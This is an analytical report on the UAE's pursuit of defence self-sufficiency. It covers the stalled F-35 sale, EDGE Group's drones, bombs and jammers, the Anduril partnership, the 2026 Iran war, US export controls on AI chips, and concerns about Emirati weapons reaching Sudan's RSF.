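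The American case is that many countries depend on the F-35, so a leak in Abu Dhabi would have irreversibly exposed the aircraft of the United States and every other operator as well. Washington had already expelled Turkey, a NATO ally, from the F-35 programme for buying a Russian air defence system, and Britain had banned Huawei from its 5G networks under American pressure. The UAE promised to keep Huawei out of its military systems, but Harding doubted that any country could separate civilian and military networks so neatly. The UAE's other contacts with China made that promise harder to trust. Chinese military aircraft had unloaded unidentified crates in the country in early 2021, and a joint laboratory with the Chinese arms maker NORINCO was exhibiting drones.

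The American case for conditions on flight data and maintenance is strong, because a buyer's good intentions cannot guarantee security. The case for restricting where the UAE could fight is weaker. That dispute was about foreign policy, and the UAE was right to call it a question of sovereignty.

### Was the suspension a bargaining move?

Earlier in December 2021, the UAE had ordered 80 Rafale fighters from France for €14 billion ($15.8 billion). Rumley saw the order as a tactic the UAE had used before. In the late 1990s, the UAE bought 30 French Mirage 2000-9s and warned that it would look elsewhere for more jets if the United States did not improve its F-16 offer. The UAE eventually got a version of the F-16 more advanced than the US Air Force's own.

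Other details fit this reading. A lower-ranking Emirati official wrote the letter, and an Emirati delegation went to Washington for talks the same week. The official who announced the suspension called the United States the UAE's "preferred provider" and said talks might reopen.

The Rafale order is weaker evidence than it looks, because the UAE probably needed the aircraft anyway. The War Zone described them as potential long-term replacements for the Mirages, so the UAE would still have to replace its American F-16s. The Rafales did give the UAE time to wait for better terms. The first F-35s were originally due in 2027, so the UAE does not yet have fewer jets than it would have had without the suspension.

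The suspension probably began partly as a bargaining move, but it did not produce a better offer that the UAE accepted. In January 2022 Krieg expected Washington to make a "meaningless concession" that would let the sale go through, but nearly five years later no sale has followed.

### The sale since 2021

The two governments have negotiated periodically since then. In April 2024 the UAE sent defence officials to both Beijing and Washington within a few weeks, according to *Emirati F-35 prospects languish amid high-stakes Chinese, US courting* (Gosselin-Malo, 2024). That September, Reuters published two seemingly contradictory stories a day apart. In the first, several people familiar with the matter said the UAE planned to resume talks on the F-35s and armed drones if Trump won the presidential election. In the second, a senior Emirati official said it had no such plan, whoever won. The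 official repeated the three reasons from 2021, saying they "underpin our ongoing position", according to The Jerusalem Post's *UAE does not plan to re-open F-35 fighter jet talks with US*. Both stories could be accurate, since a government hoping for better terms from the next president has little reason to say so before the election.

After Trump won, the US and the UAE signed a letter of intent on a "major defense partnership" in May 2025, but it did not lead to an F-35 sale. In December 2025 Huawei was still among the obstacles, according to Breaking Defense's *Middle East fighter jet deals, missile defenses and peace talks* (2025), and South Korea had reportedly included its new KF-21 fighter in a $15 billion arms package offered to the UAE. The UAE keeps improving its F-16s, and in March 2026 the administration notified Congress of a $644 million sale of munitions and upgrades for them.

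Saudi Arabia has since overtaken the UAE in the pursuit of the F-35. Trump promised it the jet in November 2025, according to Axios' *U.S. will sell Saudi Arabia advanced F-35 fighter jets, Trump says* (2025), although the kingdom has not normalised relations with Israel. On 17 September 2026 the State Department approved the sale of 48 F-35s for $24.3 billion, according to Gulf News' *US approves sale of 48 F-35 jets to Saudi Arabia*. This time the department said that the sale "will not alter the military balance in the region". In *Saudi Arabia notches win with F-35 sale*, Morganbesser (2026) expected opposition in Congress, which still had to review the sale.

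The Saudi approval suggests that Chinese ties do not automatically rule out an F-35 sale. US intelligence analysts had reportedly warned that China could obtain the jet's technology through its partnerships with Saudi Arabia, but the administration approved the sale anyway. It may have imposed strict safeguards that are not yet public. The UAE would find it harder to accept a refusal now that its neighbour and rival has an offer, and the Congressional Research Service wrote on 30 September 2026 that the Saudi sale may revive Emirati interest. The UAE and the United States still had no agreement then.

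A new Emirati deal could cost more than the old one. The Saudi estimate is about $506 million per aircraft, compared with $208 million in the 2020 offer to the UAE, though the two packages probably include different amounts of equipment and support. A new deal would also face opposition in Congress over Sudan, where UN monitors have implicated the UAE in backing the Rapid Support Forces (RSF). The UAE denies this. Senator Chris Van Hollen and Representative Sara Jacobs have introduced bills to restrict arms exports to the UAE until the administration certifies that the country is not arming the RSF.

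## How self-sufficient EDGE has made the UAE in drones and AI

EDGE has given the UAE a good deal of independence in small weapons such as guided bombs, jammers and loitering munitions, which are small drones that circle an area and destroy themselves by striking a target. It has not built a substitute for the F-35 or the MQ-9B. The table applies the four freedoms to particular systems. Its entries are judgements, because EDGE publishes little about its suppliers.

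| System | Make | Use | Modify | Export |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow loitering munitions | In Abu Dhabi, probably with some foreign parts | Free | Largely free | Sold to Serbia |
| Desert Sting-16 guided bomb | In the UAE | Free, on aircraft that can carry it | Free, but each new type of aircraft needs its maker's help | Probably free |
| Reach-S and Jernas-S armed drones | In the UAE, with Brazilian design help on the Reach-S | Free | Largely free | Depends on foreign parts |
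| Jeniah combat drone | Not yet | – | – | – |
| Omen drone | With the US firm Anduril, at full rate by the end of 2028 | Probably under US conditions | Needs Anduril | Needs US approval if it carries military equipment |
| MQ-9B | Local production proposed | Under US conditions | Needs US permission | Needs US consent |

### Loitering munitions, bombs and small drones

The Shadow comes closest to full independence. EDGE assembles it in Abu Dhabi, and there is no sign that another government can veto its use. Barton (2026) reported in *DIMDEX 2026* that Serbia had become its first export customer. One sale does not prove that EDGE could sell the Shadow anywhere, since a foreign engine or sensor could still make it subject to the supplier's export rules.

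EDGE has advertised features for its Hunter loitering munitions that it has not shown in flight. Binnie's *Edge unveils Hunter 5 loitering munition prototype in test video* describes a prototype that flew in November 2023 with a fixed undercarriage, rigid wings and a two-cylinder petrol engine started by hand. EDGE's promotional image showed folding wings and no undercarriage.

EDGE makes its own guided bombs but needs other companies' help to fit them to aircraft. An aircraft's computer has to recognise a bomb, give it a target and release it safely, which usually requires the aircraft maker's cooperation. In January 2024, EDGE announced that it was fitting the Desert Sting-16 to the Bayraktar TB2 with Baykar, the drone's Turkish manufacturer. Al Marar told Barton two years later that the work was complete. Aviation Week's *IDEX* reports that EDGE is also fitting its Al Tariq and Thunder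 weapons to the French Rafale F4. EDGE still wants foreign help to develop the weapons themselves. *Edge and Safran sign pact to develop next-generation smart weapons* (Essaid, 2026) reported an agreement with the French company Safran in June.

The Reach-S is an armed surveillance drone similar to the TB2. The UAE ordered 100 in November 2023, before EDGE had finished developing it. IISS gives its price as $1.1 million, compared with $3.5 million to $5 million for rival drones, and notes that the Brazilian engineering firm Akaer worked on the design. In 2025 Al Bannai announced that the Jeer, a drone priced at $499,000, would replace the 100 on order. In January 2026 Al Marar named the Jernas-S as the successor, at a fifth of the Reach-S's cost. The Jernas-S may be the Jeer under a new name, since the two have similar weights and endurance, though the prices do not match. The UAE government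 can change an order like this more easily because it owns EDGE.

These drones do not replace the Chinese Wing Loong II. The Jernas-S carries 155 kg, less than a third of the Wing Loong II's payload, and flies for 15 hours. EDGE advertises a larger model, the Reach-M, with a payload of 300 kg. The UAE still relies on foreign suppliers for heavy armed drones, and IISS lists 60 Turkish Akıncıs for it from around 2023, each able to carry 1,500 kg.

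### Has Jeniah flown?

Jeniah is EDGE's most ambitious drone, a stealthy jet with a planned take-off weight of four tonnes. A scale model has flown, but the full-size aircraft has not.

Confusion over whether the JENIAH combat drone had flown began in March 2024, when EDGE publicised a flight at its test range. Army Recognition's *UAE's Edge Group Conducts First Test Flight of the Locally-Made JENIAH* (2024) described this as the drone's first flight and gave its speed as 1,050 km/h. But Aviacionline's *EDGE moves forward with flight testing of JENIAH, UAE’s unmanned combat aircraft* (2024) said a scale model had flown, and IISS describes the aircraft in EDGE's video as a small demonstrator. Aviation Week wrote that the combat drone had not flown.

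The strongest evidence that the full-size Jeniah could not have flown in 2024 is that it had no engine. In 2025, Times Aerospace's *The spirit of the Jeniah UCAV continues to evolve* reported that EDGE had not selected one and was still talking to manufacturers. The reported speed is probably the one planned for the finished drone. EDGE was still showing a mock-up at the Dubai Airshow in November 2025, and IISS does not expect a flight before 2028 or 2029.

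### What AI does in EDGE's products

EDGE promised at its launch to put artificial intelligence in all its products, but there is little public evidence of what the AI does. In a drone, AI might steer when jamming cuts off satellite navigation, pick out targets in camera images, or coordinate several aircraft with little human direction. The Jeniah model flew without a pilot on board, but an ordinary autopilot can also do that.

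Claims that Jeniah can recognise targets are harder to credit. Army Recognition's *EDGE Jeniah combat drone marks UAE move into heavy stealth combat drones* attributes them to unnamed "industry insiders" and acknowledges that EDGE has not fully disclosed the drone's mission systems. An article that EDGE sponsored in FlightGlobal claimed that Jeniah could do much of the work of a "loyal wingman", an AI-controlled drone that accompanies piloted jets, but acknowledged that EDGE had no drone built for that purpose. Jeniah has not yet flown, so this marketing claim is untested.

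The most useful AI for the UAE might be software that sorts drone footage for analysts, rather than drones that choose their own targets. IISS warns that Gulf states may not have enough people to operate all their drones and analyse the results, and the UAE has only about 1.1 million citizens.

The clearest example of AI in EDGE's plans is Lattice, AI-driven command and control software made by the US defence technology company Anduril. EDGE is to gain access to it through a joint venture with Anduril, according to Zawya's *EDGE Group and Anduril Industries to form landmark UAE-US joint venture*.

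### Omen and the other American partnerships

The venture's first product is Omen, a drone about three metres tall that takes off from its tail and tilts forward to fly like an aeroplane. Breaking Defense's *Anduril, EDGE ink joint venture for drone sales* (2025) reported that the UAE had ordered 50 and that the partners planned full-rate production by the end of 2028. Anduril expects to build them at an EDGE factory in the UAE, but would build any American orders in Ohio. Semafor's *UAE to build drones with Anduril as US partner* (2025) called the venture EDGE's biggest deal with a US company.

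The companies have not made clear who owns Omen's design, but Anduril probably owns most of it. According to DroneXL (2025), Anduril began work on Omen in 2019 and flew demonstrators in 2020, five years before it announced the venture. It says it had already spent $850 million, while EDGE is investing $200 million. The companies call their future work joint development, so EDGE may own part of what they add. Kamel's *Edge and Anduril in joint venture to build 'AI-powered' drones* reports that Anduril also plans an engineering centre in the UAE, with 25 to 50 staff for Omen at first.

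US export law still applies to Omens assembled in the UAE. Anduril describes Omen as dual-use, meaning it has both civilian and military uses, and keeps the aircraft separate from the equipment it carries. DroneXL reports that the airframe and the core of Lattice count as non-military items, which face lighter rules, though the US Commerce Department still controls many dual-use goods. The UAE might need little more than a Commerce Department check to sell Omens abroad for relaying phone signals. If it fitted them with military sensors or weapons, stricter US controls would apply, along with the UAE's own. Local assembly therefore does much more to secure the UAE's supply than to let it export freely.

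In 2023 General Atomics planned to fit EDGE weapons to the MQ-9B, although the UAE had not received the drone. A company spokesman told Breaking Defense that five EDGE weapons seemed suitable. Ryan Bohl, an analyst at the consultancy RANE, said this would help the UAE's "defense independence strategy" and might let it sell the weapons to other countries that fly the drone. The UAE would control the weapons, but its independence would be limited because Washington would still control the aircraft.

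General Atomics has since found another Emirati partner for production, signing a memorandum of understanding in January 2026 with Calidus, an Abu Dhabi company separate from EDGE. General Atomics' *GA-ASI and Calidus Sign MOU To Collaborate on Co-Production of MQ-9B* (2026) describes "prospective" production of the MQ-9B and of Gambit, a drone designed to fly with piloted jets. The work could include airframe manufacturing, final assembly and flight tests. The memorandum is not an order, and the Missile Technology Control Regime, which forbids members to export factories for the largest drones, may obstruct the plan. It is unclear whether Washington's looser reading of those rules extends to production.

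### The test of the 2026 war

The war with Iran was the first large test of EDGE's products in defence of the UAE. Iran began attacking on 28 February 2026, after American and Israeli strikes. By 8 April the UAE had engaged 537 ballistic missiles, 26 cruise missiles and 2,256 drones, according to defence ministry figures in Shephard's *Eurosatory 2026* (2026).

Al Bannai said in May that jammers developed and made in the UAE had "tackled" 85 per cent of the drones (Dayanand, *UAE-made jammers tackled 85% of drones launched from Iran, says EDGE Chairman*). A jammer drowns out the satellite or radio signals a drone relies on, making the drone lose its way or crash. If the percentage is right, the jammers stopped about 1,900 drones.

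The claim is plausible. Iranian officials said that Israel's electronic warfare surprised them in earlier attacks, which suggests that their drones are vulnerable to jamming. But Albert Vidal of IISS told Iskandarani that the figures were difficult to verify independently. The Emirati government has made checking harder. Janes found that after 10 March the defence ministry stopped distinguishing ballistic missiles it intercepted from those that landed. The Elrom Center at Tel Aviv University cites reported interception rates above 95 per cent for both missiles and drones, but says censorship makes them hard to confirm. Even with full records, it could be hard to tell whether a jammer or another defence brought down a particular drone.

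The speed of the work is better evidence of sovereign capability than the percentage of drones stopped. Khaleej Times' *UAE-made jammers stopped 85% of Iranian drones amid nearly 3,000 attacks* describes EDGE engineers receiving a request for an upgrade at 4 pm and installing it before 10 the next morning. Al Bannai said some products went from nothing to operational use in 30 days, instead of the usual two years. These are EDGE's own accounts, but they describe a freedom the UAE would not have had with the F-35, because it would have had to update the jet's threat databases through an American centre.

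EDGE could also draw on its existing workforce. Rashid (2026), in *Edge Group, the defence conglomerate driving the UAE's fast-growing arms industry*, found that EDGE's engineering subsidiary, EPI, was making bomb casings with staff who normally served the aerospace, oil and gas industries. Factories ran three shifts, and some employees reportedly slept on the floor.

Jammers could not protect the UAE from ballistic missiles. It relied on American Patriot and THAAD interceptors against those, and Israeli soldiers operated at least one of their country's Iron Dome batteries in the UAE, according to the Congressional Research Service. IISS also sees some evidence that Iran is developing navigation that resists jamming, which may make jammers less effective in future.

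The war has increased Emirati demand for American weapons. Between February and September the US administration notified Congress of possible sales worth $8.6 billion:

| Equipment | Estimated value |
|---|---|
| Long-range radar linked to THAAD | $4.5 billion |
| System for defeating small drones | $2.1 billion |
| Medium-range air-to-air missiles | $1.22 billion |
| F-16 munitions and upgrades | $644 million |
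| Precision-guided rockets | $148 million |

In October the United States approved another $1 billion of rocket guidance systems, according to CNA's *US approves $1 billion arms sale to UAE* (2026). The official figures are estimates for approved sales, which may take years to deliver and may end up smaller. The $8 billion that Iskandarani counts as already spent may therefore be too high. EDGE's domestic sales in 2025 were about $1.5 billion, calculated from its total sales and export share.

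The $2.1 billion drone defence system shows especially clearly how narrow the UAE's self-sufficiency is. Al Bannai says the country is now "fully self sufficient" in jammers, yet it still wants American help against drones. That is sensible, since some drones will get past any jammer.

EDGE is developing SkyKnight, a short-range air defence system due in 2028. Its maker, Halcon, hopes to release it in phases before then, and Al Bannai expects some locally made missile defence by 2027. For higher-altitude threats such as ballistic missiles, EDGE is working with the South Korean company Hanwha. Al Bannai wants all air defence equipment to be Emirati within a few years, which looks optimistic because the UAE has not yet fielded its own short-range system.

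### Engines, parts and AI chips

Al Marar said in July 2026 that over 90 per cent of EDGE's products were Emirati and the rest came from its foreign subsidiaries, according to Al Bayan's *سيف بن زايد* (2026). This figure counts products, so it shows little about where their parts come from.

The UAE's drone purchases are also hard to classify as local or foreign. At a trade show in January 2026, it ordered $380 million worth of HT-750 helicopter drones from EDGE. Breaking Defense's *UAE signs $400M in local drone deals* (2026) counted the order as local, but the HT-750 comes from Anavia, and IISS lists its origin as both Swiss and Emirati. At the same show, the UAE gave EDGE $12 million to develop a new drone, the QX.

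Engines are probably the hardest mechanical part to replace. Iran has built drones for four decades, much of that time under sanctions, and IISS reports that some of its main models still use smuggled Austrian engines. EDGE has an easier task because it can buy openly, and it plans an engine company in France as well as EPI's micro-jet plant in Abu Dhabi. Micro-jets suit small, fast drones, but EDGE wants a larger turbofan for Jeniah, the UAE's most advanced drone, so a foreign engine maker's government could gain some say over it.

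The UAE depends on American chips both to run finished AI programs on drones and to train large AI models. The small chips used on drones are hard to keep from anyone. An Iranian Shahed drone, for example, reportedly carried a module from the US company Nvidia in 2025. Training a large model takes many advanced chips in a data centre, and Washington can control those much more effectively.

On 10 July 2026 the US Commerce Department eased those controls for the UAE. The Emirati government and approved companies could now receive advanced chips without individual licences, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026). The change also removed restrictions on support for the UAE's drone programmes and let its government receive some military items without a licence.

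EDGE benefits less from the US licence exceptions than its owner, the UAE government. Covington's *US Department of Commerce Grants the UAE Additional License Exception Eligibility* (2026) lists the approved recipients of chips, including the Emirati AI company G42 and its subsidiary Core42, but not EDGE. Every end user must be on the list, so the government could not simply buy chips for EDGE to use. The exception for military items also generally excludes state-owned corporations. EDGE can apply for approval, and the Commerce Secretary is supposed to decide within 30 days.

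G42 and Core42 will lose their approval on 6 April 2027 unless they become US companies. The Commerce Department justified the new rule partly by the UAE's support for American operations against Iran, so access seems to depend on good relations. That access strengthens the UAE's AI industry but does not make it more sovereign.

### The reasons that EDGE gives

Neither EDGE nor any Emirati official is known to have publicly tied a particular programme to a US refusal. Al Bannai's remarks about the jammers and Al Marar's July interview covered national capability, exports and the war, but did not mention a refusal. EDGE told Shephard that Iran's attacks had "accelerated" its plans.

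Al Marar came closest to criticising foreign restrictions when he described EDGE's advantages to customers. He said many countries want a neutral supplier and do not want to wait months for essential equipment, and he presented the UAE's quick export permits as a strength. The implied criticism could apply to European governments as much as to Washington.

### Fewer controls and the war in Sudan

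Quick permits also leave less time to ask how a buyer will use a weapon. A government that depends on American spare parts has to consider Washington's reaction before it passes weapons to an armed group, but it has less reason to do so if it owns the factory that makes them.

This worry is most serious in Sudan. The US State Department says the RSF, the paramilitaries the UAE is accused of backing, have committed genocide in Darfur. IISS writes that the RSF seem to have received Emirati one-way attack drones and used them for long-range strikes, though it does not identify the manufacturer. Amnesty International said the RSF had used EDGE armoured vehicles fitted with French weapons. EDGE denies selling weapons used in Sudan, and the UAE denies backing the RSF.

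If Amnesty is right that the French equipment reached Sudan, foreign controls on components are a weak safeguard. They still give the supplier evidence of misuse and a reason to stop further deliveries. Nobody abroad would have either if the weapon were made entirely in the UAE.

Senator Chris Van Hollen, a sponsor of the bills to restrict US arms exports over Sudan, also proposed a resolution in March 2026 to block the sale of F-16 munitions. Other members of Congress, including Senator Joni Ernst, have defended the partnership. The bills could not stop the UAE from supplying drones made without American parts. They would put the most pressure on air defence, which the UAE needs against Iran and for which it depends heavily on the United States.
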